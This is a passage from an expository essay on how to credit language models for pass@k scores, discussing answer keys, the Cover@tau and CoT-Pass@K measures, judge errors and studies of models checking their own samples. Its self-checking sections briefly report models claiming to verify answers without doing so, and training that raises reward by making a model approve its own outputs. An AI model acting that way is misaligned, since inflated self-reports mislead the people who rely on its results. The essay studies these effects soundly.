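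A theorem of Leslie Valiant's, which Aaronson presents in his discussion of how learning from examples is possible, gives an idea of how many tests are enough. Suppose that someone fixes the N programs first and then draws m test inputs at random from the inputs that matter in use. A program that is wrong on more than a share ε of those inputs passes all m tests with a probability below (1 − ε)^m. The chance that any of up to N such programs passes is then below N(1 − ε)^m, and this is at most δ if

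m ≥ (1/ε) ln(N/δ).

With an error rate of 5% and a 1% risk of accepting a faulty program, one program needs 93 tests, while 1,024 programs need 231. Each doubling of the number of samples adds about 14 tests. So a test suite adequate for one program may be too weak for a thousand, but the number of tests needed grows much more slowly than the number of samples. The calculation only works if the tests resemble real use, which hand-picked tests may not.

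### The waterfall that plays chess

A philosophical dispute about waterfalls raises a similar question about credit. Hilary Putnam and John Searle each argued, in different versions, that what a computation is about depends on an outside observer. The physics of a waterfall takes each initial state to a different final state. An observer can number n initial states from 1 to n, choose a suitable numbering for the final states, and interpret the waterfall as carrying out any rearrangement of those numbers, including one that represents good chess moves. On this argument, a waterfall computes chess as much as it computes anything.

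Aaronson replies that to get chess moves out of a waterfall, a player would need an efficient procedure for turning a chess position into an initial state of the water, and another for turning the final state into a good move. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any such procedures would solve the chess problem themselves and make no real use of the waterfall. He conjectures that for every chess program that can consult the waterfall, there is an equally good program that uses similar time and memory but doesn't consult it.

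The same removal test works for a language model with a verifier. It replaces the model with a source of random outputs, keeps the verifier and the number of tries, and compares the scores. On AIME problems with 1,024 tries and an answer key, the random source reaches 64%, so the model adds much less than its score suggests. On long programs with strict tests, the random source would practically never succeed, so nearly all of the success depends on the model.

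Aaronson adds a condition from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Researchers in that field compare problems by translating one into another. To identify the hardest problems in P, the class that a computer can solve in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, they restrict the translator, for example to a very small memory. If the translator could use polynomial time, it could solve the original problem without using the other one, and we would learn nothing from the comparison. Aaronson concludes that it is meaningful to call a waterfall's computation equivalent to a chess program's only if the translator is too weak to solve the problem alone.

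An answer key fails this condition because whoever holds it can read out the right answer without drawing any samples. Unit tests come closer to meeting it, since they can run a program and compare the results but can't write a general program that produces them. An answer key still differs from the waterfall's interpreter, which can do any amount of work between the water and the chess move. A key that only chooses among eight finished samples contributes at most three bits, however much it contains. The removal test shows whether the generator matters, and the log₂ N bound limits how much the verifier could have done in its place.

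### Counting only repeated successes

A guesser that is right once is unlikely to be right again and again. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) uses this fact to filter out guessing on multiple-choice questions. If a guesser is right with probability r on each try, its chance of being right at least m times in M tries is

Σ C(M, j) r^j (1 − r)^(M−j), summed over j from m to M.

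On a question with five options, a random guesser given ten tries has an 89% chance of being right at least once, a 3% chance of being right at least five times, and about a one in ten million chance of being right all ten times. The guesser would get credit for most questions under pass@10, but for very few under a rule that requires at least five right answers.

The threshold measure that Dragoi and colleagues propose for the dispute over RLVR applies the same idea. They call it Cover@τ, where τ is the share of samples that must be correct for a problem to count. If problem i has success rate p_i and there are T problems, then

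Cover@τ = (number of problems with p_i ≥ τ) / T.

At τ = 0.2, a problem counts only if the model gets it right at least once in five tries on average. Raising the threshold shifts the measure from problems the model can sometimes solve to problems it solves dependably. Dragoi and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models that both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first is right half the time on every problem, while the second always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The first scores higher at thresholds up to 0.5 and the second scores higher above that, but the first has the higher pass@k at every k above 1.

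Cover@τ and pass@k are closely related. For one problem, the derivative of 1 − (1 − p)^k with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1), so the chance of success in k tries equals the area under k(1 − τ)^(k−1) between τ = 0 and τ = p. Averaging over all problems gives

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ.

Pass@k is therefore a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. For k = 1, the weights are equal and pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. As k grows, the weight moves towards τ = 0. At k = 1,024, about 64% of it falls on thresholds below 0.001, which a uniform guesser meets on every AIME problem, and over 99.99% falls on thresholds below 0.01. Pass@1024 is therefore almost the same whether a model solves a problem 2% of the time or 90% of the time.

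The identity also implies that a model with a higher Cover@τ at every threshold has a higher pass@k at every k. So if the pass@k curves cross and a base model overtakes a trained model at large k, the base model must have the higher Cover@τ at some threshold, normally a very low one. Cover@τ is therefore consistent with Yue and colleagues' measurements, and it shows that the base model's lead is on problems it rarely solves.

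Dragoi and colleagues' clearest case is a set of probability problems from OMEGA, a benchmark of program-generated mathematics problems. The set has only 30 different answers, and the starting model reached a pass@k of 100% on it with 8,192 tries. Choosing among 8,192 samples can convey 13 bits, but picking out one of 30 answers takes fewer than 5. Someone guessing uniformly among the 30 values would almost certainly be right at least once in a few hundred tries. On a version of the task whose test problems differ in kind from the training problems, the starting model's coverage is still strong at thresholds below 0.01 but has fallen sharply at 0.025.

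The researchers also trained the starting model with several algorithms and compared the results on five OMEGA tasks and on an integration task from Reasoning Gym, another benchmark of generated problems. The starting model, which they call the base model, was the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B. The algorithms included PPO, from which GRPO derives, and GSPO, a variant of GRPO that weighs whole outputs instead of single tokens. They also included KL-Cov, which adds a penalty that keeps outputs from becoming too uniform, and GRPO-Unlikeliness, which gives an extra reward for correct solutions to which the model assigns a low probability.

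| Model | OMEGA pass@1 | OMEGA Cover@0.2 | OMEGA Cover@0.8 | Integration pass@1 | Integration Cover@0.2 | Integration Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.34% | 14.94% | 1.10% | 49.67% | 55.67% | 39.67% |
| GRPO | 17.86% | 22.66% | 11.98% | 59.66% | 66.00% | 48.67% |
| GSPO | 18.00% | 20.26% | 15.36% | 56.14% | 57.67% | 48.00% |
| PPO | 18.38% | 22.66% | 13.68% | 57.94% | 60.00% | 55.67% |
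| KL-Cov | 28.34% | 33.58% | 23.34% | 58.55% | 62.00% | 56.33% |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 17.02% | 20.94% | 11.94% | 43.98% | 51.67% | 34.00% |

On OMEGA, every trained model beats the starting model at both thresholds. The difference is largest at 0.8, where the trained models reliably solve 11 to 21 times as many problems. On the integration task, GRPO has the best pass@1 and Cover@0.2, but KL-Cov and PPO are about seven points ahead of it at 0.8. GRPO-Unlikeliness does worse there than its starting model, so training doesn't always help even by this standard.

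The definition does not determine the right threshold, τ. To exclude guessing, τ has to be higher than the guesser's success rate, which is 3.3% for 30 equally likely answers but only 0.1% for an AIME answer. A threshold of 1% would be enough on AIME, where a uniform guesser has less than one chance in 50 million of being right in at least 1% of 1,024 samples. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 are much higher than excluding guessing requires, and test whether the model is reliable.

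A model can be unreliable on a problem without being lucky when it succeeds. One of the Codex problems in the first section had a success rate of 0.005, so it fails any threshold above 0.5%. But if the tests are strict, guessing would not produce a working program once in 200 tries. The search supplied about 7.6 bits, and the model supplied the rest of the program. Cover@τ is a good correction when answers are short. When they are long and hard to get right by luck, it excludes solutions that the model did produce, and whether those solutions should count depends on who does the selecting.

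### Requiring valid reasoning as well

A model can also be reliably right for bad reasons, and Dragoi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure checks only final answers. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed CoT-Pass@K to exclude such cases. To estimate it, they take the formula for pass@k and count only the d samples that have both a right answer and a valid chain of thought:

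1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k).

They call a chain of reasoning correct if it is logically accurate and complete. They argue that pass@k overstates base models' reasoning ability because these models often reach right answers through wrong or unfinished reasoning.

In one published example, an AIME24 problem asks how many rectangles fit inside a regular twelve-sided polygon if each side of the rectangle lies on a side or diagonal of the polygon. Qwen2.5-32B considered only some of the diagonals, counted pairs of lines whether or not they could form a rectangle, and halved its total of 630 to get 315, the right answer. In a problem about a tetrahedron, the model used a wrong volume formula, put wrong numbers into a determinant, and then gave the correct answer of 104 without carrying out the calculation. That looks more like recall than luck, since AIME24 problems may have been in the training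 data, and uniform guessing is a poor baseline for a model that has already seen the answer.

Flawed reasoning becomes a larger share of the accepted samples as success becomes rarer. Wen and colleagues write α for the chance that a valid chain ends in the right answer, and β for the chance that an invalid one does. If a fraction c of all chains are valid, the valid share of the accepted samples is

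cα / (cα + (1 − c)β).

Suppose that α is 0.9 and β is 0.001, the rate at which uniform guessing gets an AIME answer right. When 1% of the chains are valid, about 90% of the accepted samples have valid reasoning. That share falls to 47% when 0.1% of the chains are valid, and to 8% when 0.01% are. The reasoning therefore most needs checking in successes that appear only after a thousand tries, which also determine which model scores highest at large k.

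To test their view, Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RLVR model trained from it, on five mathematics benchmarks with up to 1,024 tries per problem. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so they used an 8-billion-parameter language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as a judge. It checked each chain of thought three times, and the researchers reported results under three rules, which accepted a chain if any, most or all of the verdicts were favourable.

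With ordinary pass@k, Wen and colleagues saw the same pattern as Yue and colleagues. With CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead of the base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of tries up to 1,024. The lead was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model couldn't have memorized the answers. On MATH-500 and AMC23, another set of competition problems, the difference was much smaller, because the base model already solved most problems in a few tries. On Minerva, the trained model did not improve. Wen and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics problems with whole-number answers prepared it poorly for Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers.

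If these results are right, a good part of the base model's apparent advantage on AIME comes from correct answers reached without valid reasoning. However, the results come from one pair of models and depend on the judge, and only two of the five benchmarks show the effect clearly.

### A judge that makes mistakes

CoT-Pass@K replaces a verifier that checks answers perfectly with one that also checks reasoning, but imperfectly. Wen and colleagues recognize this as a main limitation of their study. They checked some of the judge model's verdicts by hand on difficult problems and asked for three verdicts per chain to reduce errors. If the judge wrongly approves a flawed chain with probability f, and its mistakes are independent, it approves the chain all three times with probability f³. An error rate of 30% then falls to 2.7%. But mistakes by the same model on the same text are unlikely to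 be independent, because whatever makes the judge miss a flaw once may make it miss the flaw all three times.

Drawing more samples makes the problem worse. Suppose 20 of a model's 1,024 samples reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and each has a 2.7% chance of passing all three checks. The chance that at least one passes is then 42%, and if one does, CoT-Pass@K records the question as solved. A larger k gives flawed reasoning more chances to get past the judge, much as it gives a guesser more chances to match the answer key.

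A later audit, *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, found a more serious problem. It kept Wen and colleagues' prompt, three verdicts and acceptance rules, and planted errors in the reasoning and the final answer separately. Corrupting the reasoning hardly changed how often any of the judges accepted a solution. The verdicts depended mainly on whether the reasoning and the answer agreed, and the original judge approved most wrong answers. Where most answers are right, such a judge rejects little, and CoT-Pass@K becomes almost the same as pass@k. The average difference between the two measures fell from 19.7 points to 4.1 from one generation of solver models to the next.

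Other evidence suggests that showing a judge the reasoning can make it less accurate. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that weak judges accept more answers after seeing the reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, a model related to Wen and colleagues' judge, most of the increase on a set of factual questions came from wrong answers it had first rejected. A stronger judge erred in the opposite direction, wrongly changing its verdict to "incorrect" on 14% of the samples.

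The trained model's lead on AIME may still be real despite these findings. Wen and colleagues found a difference between pass@k and CoT-Pass@K, which a judge that approved everything would not have produced. The judge may have detected invalid steps, or it may have preferred the fuller and better organized solutions that trained models tend to write. The hand-checked examples show that it caught some real errors, but they don't show how much of the lead comes from better reasoning.

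The same doubt applies to related measures. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) credits a model with coherent reasoning on a problem if at least one of its right answers has an error-free chain. To find the errors, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, translate each response into formal logic and classify its mistakes. This makes the standard more explicit, but it still relies on GPT-4o to translate correctly. A proof checker avoids this difficulty because it tests every step by fixed rules, though someone first has to state the problem correctly in its formal language.

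## Generator–verifier gaps and whether a model can check its own samples

Every verifier discussed so far has been separate from the model that produced the samples. If a model could pick out its own correct samples, nobody would have to supply a verifier, and the credit would go to the model. This is plausible because checking an answer often takes less work than finding it.

### Puzzles and facts

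In a 4×4 sudoku, each row, column and 2×2 box must contain the numbers 1 to 4 once. A puzzle with twelve empty cells can be filled in 4^12, or about 16.8 million, ways, but checking a filled grid only requires looking at four rows, four columns, four boxes and the original clues. The difference grows with the size of the grid. Sudoku on grids of any size is NP-complete, which means a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but nobody knows a fast general way to find one. Most computer scientists believe none exists, though they have not proved it.

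Checking the answer to a factual question depends on the same knowledge as producing it. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Burkina Faso can't confirm that it is Ouagadougou by inspecting the word. Recognising a name may still be easier than recalling it, as in a multiple-choice exam.

Language models show a similar pattern. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models solve problems from nine benchmarks and judge each other's answers. Checking helped most with sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics, and least with questions that depend on general or specialist knowledge. Matrix multiplication also gained little, which Lu and colleagues attribute to a product being no faster to check than to compute. Multiplying both sides by a random vector is a faster check, but it helps a model only if the model knows the method and uses it.

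The same caution applies to the sudoku argument. Complexity theory compares the best possible methods for solving and checking, and a language model may use neither. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) argues that a task's complexity should hardly matter to a model that works by approximate retrieval, producing text that resembles what it has seen. How well a model checks answers therefore has to be measured rather than inferred from the task's complexity.

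### Skill at checking and the gain from it

A large generator–verifier gap makes the selection gap smaller, because a model that is good at recognising right answers returns more of the ones it samples. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, a hundred samples will contain at least one right answer 63% of the time. If the model recognises right answers perfectly, it returns one every time the samples contain one, and the selection gap is zero. If it judges answers no better than chance, it returns a right answer 1% of the time, and the selection gap is 62 percentage points.

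Comparing a model's raw accuracy at solving and at checking can mislead. Suppose only 1% of a model's answers to a problem are correct. If it judges them by flipping a coin, it is right half the time, so it seems 49 points better at checking than at solving, even though its verdicts are useless. If it rejects every answer, it is 99% accurate but never returns one. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) avoids this by subtracting the accuracy of always giving the more common verdict.

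Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, directly measure how much accuracy improves when a model checks its own samples. They filter the samples by the model's own verdicts and subtract the original accuracy from the accuracy of the samples that remain. They call the difference the generation–verification gap, a third meaning of that term. Lu and colleagues use a closely related measure called verifier gain.

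For one problem, the gain follows from a formula of the same form as Wen and colleagues' for valid reasoning. If a sample is right with probability p, and the model accepts right samples with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, the share of accepted samples that are right is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by t/f, so it helps whenever t is larger than f. When right answers are rare, f has to be very small. The table shows the share of accepted samples that are right when the model accepts 90% of its right samples.

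| Chance that a sample is right | Model accepts 10% of wrong samples | Model accepts 1% | Model accepts 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 47.6% | 90.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 8.3% | 47.4% |

A model that accepts one in ten of its wrong answers can usefully check its work on problems it solves half the time. But on a problem it solves once in a thousand tries, more than 99% of the answers it accepts are wrong. In the terms of the previous section, the search supplies about 10 bits of such a success, while a self-check with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 supplies log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. We would need evidence that the model very rarely accepts its own wrong answers before crediting it with solutions that take a thousand samples and an answer key to find.

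### What a perfect verifier can add

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, study theoretically how much a verifier could help under ideal conditions. Their process verifier checks whether the beginning of a text has any continuation that would meet the requirement. The goal is to find a single valid output that the generator could have produced. They assume that the verifier never errs and that an algorithm can learn about the generator only by querying it for next tokens.

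In their simplest example, the generator writes D binary digits by flipping a fair coin, and only the string of D zeros is valid. A system that checks only finished strings needs 2^D attempts on average, each taking D calls to the generator. A system that checks each digit as it appears needs an average of two calls per digit. For 20 digits, the first system needs about 21 million calls and the second needs 40. But the verifier could find the string without the generator if it were given both possible digits to check at each position. By the removal test from the previous section, all the credit goes to the verifier.

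Another of their theorems uses the knapsack problem, which here means choosing numbers from a list that add up exactly to a target. From 4, 7, 9 and 15, the only way to reach 24 is 9 + 15. A proposed choice is quick to check, but finding one is NP-hard in general, even when the generator gives every choice some probability. A perfect process verifier would make the task easy by indicating after each number whether a solution was still possible, but to do that it would have to solve the knapsack problem itself. Assuming a perfect process verifier therefore means assuming that the hard part of the work is already done, much like assuming the interpreter of Aaronson's waterfall.

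Botta and colleagues also construct a task whose difficulty comes from the generator. The output must be D binary digits with an even number of ones. After the first D − 1 digits, the generator always adds the digit that makes the number of ones odd, except after one secret sequence. An algorithm can find that sequence only by trying sequences on the generator, and the number of possibilities doubles with each extra digit. Their process verifier would not help, since any unfinished string can still be completed to have an even number of ones.

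Even a perfect process verifier can change the relative frequencies of a generator's valid outputs. Suppose a generator flips a fair coin three times to produce a string of 0s and 1s, which must include at least one 0. Seven of the eight strings qualify, so keeping the generator's proportions would give each a probability of 1/7. If the system instead checks each digit as it is generated and redraws any that fail, it produces 110 with probability 1/4 and the other six with probability 1/8 each, because after 11 it redraws until it gets a 0.

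Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Flood and Harvest*, ask what a perfect proof checker contributes to finding mathematics worth knowing. In their model, the checker can tell without error whether a statement is valid, and an unknown subset of the valid statements is valuable. The generator is given a growing list of valuable statements, representing the published literature, and has to keep producing new ones forever. The theorems assume that each statement's value is fixed, that the possible combinations of valid and valuable sets can be put in a numbered list, and that an adversary chooses the examples. They do not account for the effort of finding proofs.

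With the checker, a generator can eventually cover every unpublished valuable statement without asserting anything false, by producing every valid statement that is not yet in the literature. Li and colleagues prove that without the checker, there are cases in which no generator can do this. But the checker doesn't help to tell valuable theorems from worthless ones, because its verdicts don't depend on which valid statements are valuable. For example, Li and colleagues wrote a short script that produced a verified equation involving the golden ratio, the Gamma function and the Riemann zeta function, but whose mathematical content is 1 + 1 = 2.

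A further theorem shows how much more a generator can cover if it keeps producing worthless theorems, in a family of cases built to be hard. If the literature contains a share α of the valuable statements, a generator that produces only finitely many worthless theorems can cover at most α/2 of the valuable ones, while one that never stops producing worthless theorems can cover 1 − α/2. With α = 0.2, these shares are 10% and 90%. The worthless theorems can be rare, for example about a thousand among the first million outputs. These results describe an endless process, so they don't predict what a real system would achieve in a year.

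Pass@k doesn't measure the limit on picking out valuable theorems, because a benchmark's problems are already chosen. That limit matters when a system chooses its own problems. The proof checker then deserves credit for the absence of errors, and whatever judged the theorem to be interesting deserves credit for selecting it.

### Self-correction with and without the answers

In 2023, several groups reported that language models could improve their reasoning by reviewing their own answers. They asked a model for an answer, then a critique of that answer, and then a new answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these gains relied on the answer key. In those cases, the researchers had used the key to stop the process once the model's answer was correct, so the model could not replace a right answer with a wrong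 one.

Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the labels, for at most two rounds of correction. Besides GSM8K, they used CommonSenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Corrected, with labels | Corrected twice, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
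| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Every gain disappeared without the labels. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 usually kept its first answer, and when it changed one, it more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The GPT-4 tests used only 200 questions per benchmark, and 100 for HotpotQA, so GPT-4's two-point gain on GSM8K with labels amounts to four questions.

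Most of the largest gain could have come from the labels, without any reflection by the model. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. Suppose GPT-3.5 answers first and, whenever the label shows that the answer is wrong, someone picks at random among the untried options, up to two times. This would find the right answer to half of the questions GPT-3.5 missed, raising the score from 75.8% to 87.9%. The reported score was 89.7%.

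Huang and colleagues also found that unfair comparisons make self-correction look better. On GSM8K, three copies of a model that debated their answers over two rounds produced nine responses per question and scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%. On a writing task, an earlier paper had given the model fuller instructions in the critique than in the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions in the original prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8% and self-correction lowered it to 75.1%.

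These results are for models from 2023, and the exact figures don't carry over to current ones. The point about labels still applies, because a procedure that stops when the answer is right uses the labels as an oracle verifier, however capable the model is.

### GPT-4 as a checker of its own plans

Self-correction combines several skills, and a model might judge answers well but repair them badly. Stechly and colleagues tested these skills separately in GPT-4, using tasks where a simple program can check any solution. In Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers into an expression equal to 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that connected points have different colours. In Blocksworld, it plans moves to rearrange stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task in disguised wording.

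Each task had 100 problems. In one arrangement, GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it, and tried again with that criticism in its prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In another, the researchers asked GPT-4 the original question up to 15 times without feedback, stopping if the checking program accepted an answer.

| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program checks up to 15 samples | Right solutions GPT-4 accepts | Wrong solutions GPT-4 accepts |
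|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 28% | 79.3% | 10.4% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 40% | 4.2% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 68% | 84.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 9% | 2.9% | 0.5% |

The last two columns, which come from separate tests of GPT-4's verdicts, explain much of the pattern. In graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted wrong solutions more often than right ones, so its verdicts were worse than no check, even though checking a colouring only means comparing the two ends of each connection. In Blocksworld, it accepted right plans about 4.6 times as often as wrong ones, and self-checking raised its score by 15 points. Blocksworld was also the task GPT-4 solved most often at the first attempt, and at that success rate even a moderately accurate verifier helps.

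The drop in GPT-4's score on Game of 24 is harder to explain by its verdicts alone, because it accepted right expressions 7.6 times as often as wrong ones. Stechly and colleagues report that its criticisms were full of errors, which may have made its later attempts worse.

They conclude that most of the improvement with an outside checker came from having enough guesses and a reliable verdict, and that the content of the feedback made little difference. Their Blocksworld results are an exception. When a program checked the plans, GPT-4 reached 60% if it was told only that a plan was wrong, and 87% if it was told the first mistake in the plan. So GPT-4 could sometimes use a correct explanation of an error that it couldn't reliably find.

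### Base models that filter their own samples

Claims about latent ability usually concern base models, which Song and colleagues tested. They drew 128 responses to each question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, had each model judge each of its own responses once, and kept the responses with the best verdicts. In some tests, the verdict was the probability the model assigned to "Correct". In others, the model wrote out its reasoning and then gave a score, or compared pairs of responses in a knockout tournament.

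The smallest models gained nothing from almost any method, although they could solve some of the problems. Larger models gained on mathematics. With some kinds of verdict, such as the reasoned score, the gain as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew steadily with pretraining compute.

On factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, filtering changed accuracy by less than one percentage point at every model size. Qwen2-72B answered 41.5% of the questions correctly and gained at most 0.3 points from filtering. Its judgments of its answers apparently depended on the same knowledge as the answers themselves.

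The sudoku results are more surprising because a 4×4 grid is easy to check, yet only the largest models, with 70 or 72 billion parameters, benefited. Qwen2-72B's accuracy rose from 8.8% to 25.8%, while Qwen2-7B's stayed at about 2%. Song and colleagues suggest that pretraining data includes many examples of checked mathematics but few of checked sudoku, so a model has to work out how to check a grid, which smaller models can't do.

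Self-checking raises scores much less than an answer key does. In one comparison of Qwen2 models, filtering by the models' own verdicts, which took several forms, added 0.2 to 7.7 points. In Yue and colleagues' Omni-MATH experiment, an answer key and 256 tries added almost 59 points to Qwen2.5-7B's score. The comparison is rough because the models and problems differ, but self-checking would have to improve greatly to achieve most of the gain from an answer key.

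Song and colleagues also repeatedly trained models on their own filtered responses. The gain fell almost to zero after two or three rounds. Pass@k rose at small k but fell at large k, possibly because the models could not identify rare correct answers as correct. Such answers account for the base model's lead in Yue and colleagues' crossing curves, and they can be credited to the model alone only if it can identify them.

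### A test on problems the model never solved

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposes that models may be able to generate what they don't understand. Its experiments with text and images support this, though the results vary somewhat between tasks. If the hypothesis holds for reasoning, models may be better at producing good solutions than at judging them.

Some proposals for training models without outside feedback rely on the reverse assumption, that a base model recognises valid reasoning better than it produces it. *When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source* (ICML 2026) tested this assumption, although the paper attributes it to the generative AI paradox. The researchers registered the design and decision rule in advance. They used the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B and 51 AIME problems that it had failed to solve in all 1,024 tries. The expected advantage did not appear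 on any of their criteria, and under their rule they cancelled a planned experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model.

They also claimed a general limit on how well such models tell good reasoning from bad, based on 17 measurements of models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each measurement compared the probability a model gave the final answer after sound reasoning and after corrupted reasoning, and they found almost no difference. A reviewer noticed that the corrupted reasoning still contained the final answer, so a model could copy it and ignore the steps. After correcting this, the researchers found that models did respond to the content of the reasoning at every size they confirmed. Training models to follow instructions made their explicit yes-or-no verdicts five times better at separating good reasoning from bad. The paper now treats the general claim as partly refuted and keeps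 only the registered result.

That result is narrow. It comes from one very small model, and Song and colleagues also found little or no benefit on several tasks with models of that size. The model had never solved these problems, so it had no correct samples of its own to recognise. The result is therefore evidence against using such a model to guide its own training on problems it can't solve, but it doesn't show whether a larger model can recognise a correct solution that it has produced.

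### Recognising facts that a model can't recall

Davidson and colleagues found that models were clearly better at checking answers to factual questions than at producing them, where Song and colleagues had found almost no difference. They taught invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, to eight open models from four families, using ten paraphrased sentences for each fact. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. When training continued on unrelated material, they lost the ability to produce the facts much faster than the ability to confirm them.

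A similar pattern appeared in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, which are much newer than the models in the earlier studies. Davidson and colleagues asked them about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of the correct scores it was shown and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Asking it to think longer barely changed its accuracy at either recalling or checking.

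The two findings are compatible because the candidate answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues supplied the right and wrong answers themselves, whereas Song and colleagues had models judge answers that the models had sampled. A model already finds its own wrong answers plausible, so they are likely to be harder to reject than wrong answers from elsewhere. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether a model that recognizes right answers can also pick them out from its own samples. When a user supplies the right score and GPT 5.4 confirms it, the user deserves part of the credit.

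Recognition also has a characteristic weakness, which is that a model may accept several incompatible answers. After Davidson and colleagues replaced one invented fact with another, the models gave the new answer when asked but confirmed both the old and the new one as true. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed traces of this with weekly music charts. They were less likely to reject a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later than to reject another song from the top ten. A model with this weakness can't select the right answer by its verdicts alone.

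### Reasoning models that check as they go

The best evidence on self-checking in more recent reasoning models comes from Lu and colleagues. Their study included Qwen3 and models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, and the largest model they tested had 72 billion parameters. Each verifier reasoned about a problem and a proposed answer, then judged whether the answer was correct. Models gained least from checking their own answers, and the strongest solvers gained no more than weaker ones. Stronger models were more likely to approve a wrong answer if they or a closely related model had produced it. Checking worked better when the verifier came from a different model family, which again makes the verifier separate from the model that produced the answer.

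Lu and colleagues then compared base versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 with versions trained further, including by reinforcement learning with GRPO. The trained versions solved more problems and rejected fewer of their own correct answers. But they also accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-checking.

Even these small gains may be overstated. Lu and colleagues calculate the gain from the share of right answers among all accepted ones, which gives more weight to problems whose answers the verifier accepts often. For example, a model might always solve one problem and solve another once in a thousand tries, with a verifier that accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. Their formula gives a gain of 41 points. But if the model resamples each problem until the verifier accepts an answer, its average accuracy rises by less than half a point, because almost every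 accepted answer to the second problem is wrong. The formula is still useful for comparisons, since it predicted well which pairs of models would gain more in experiments with up to ten attempts.

The shrinking gain doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning models check badly. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already caught the mistakes it can recognise, asking it to check the remaining wrong answers again is unlikely to help. Any successful check inside the chain of thought also counts towards pass@1, the model's success rate on a single try, so it is already credited to the model without a separate verifier.

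However, a model can say it is checking its answer without doing so. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, describe "superficial self-reflection" in models trained with RLVR, which often fail to verify their own outputs reliably. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve problems did not make it better at checking its solutions to the same kind of problem, but training it to check improved both skills. Liu, Liang and colleagues train both skills together, using an outside verifier to reward correct solutions and correct verdicts.

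Training a model only on its own verdicts is riskier. According to *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a model tends to misjudge its own outputs because the same prior beliefs shape its answers and its verdicts. Because the same parameters produce both, training can also raise the reward just by making the model more likely to approve. The method counters this partly by training the verifier on examples with known correct verdicts. If a model trained this way later picks out its own right answers without an answer key, it still learned what counts as right partly from one.

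## What remains when the answer key is taken away

In ordinary use a system has no answer key, and a model's judgments of its own answers rarely make up for this. The system has to choose among its samples in some other way, such as by a vote, a second model's scores or an incomplete set of tests. Researchers can measure how much of a pass@k score depends on the key by comparing these methods with an oracle on the same samples.

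### One batch of samples, with and without the key

*Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper by researchers at Stanford, Oxford and Google DeepMind, made this comparison using 10,000 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 128 MATH problems. With the answer key, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. The researchers then selected answers without the key by majority vote, by the highest score from a reward model (a model trained to rate outputs), and by a vote weighted by those scores. All three methods levelled off at about 100 samples. The largest gain in success rate between 100 and 10,000 samples was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

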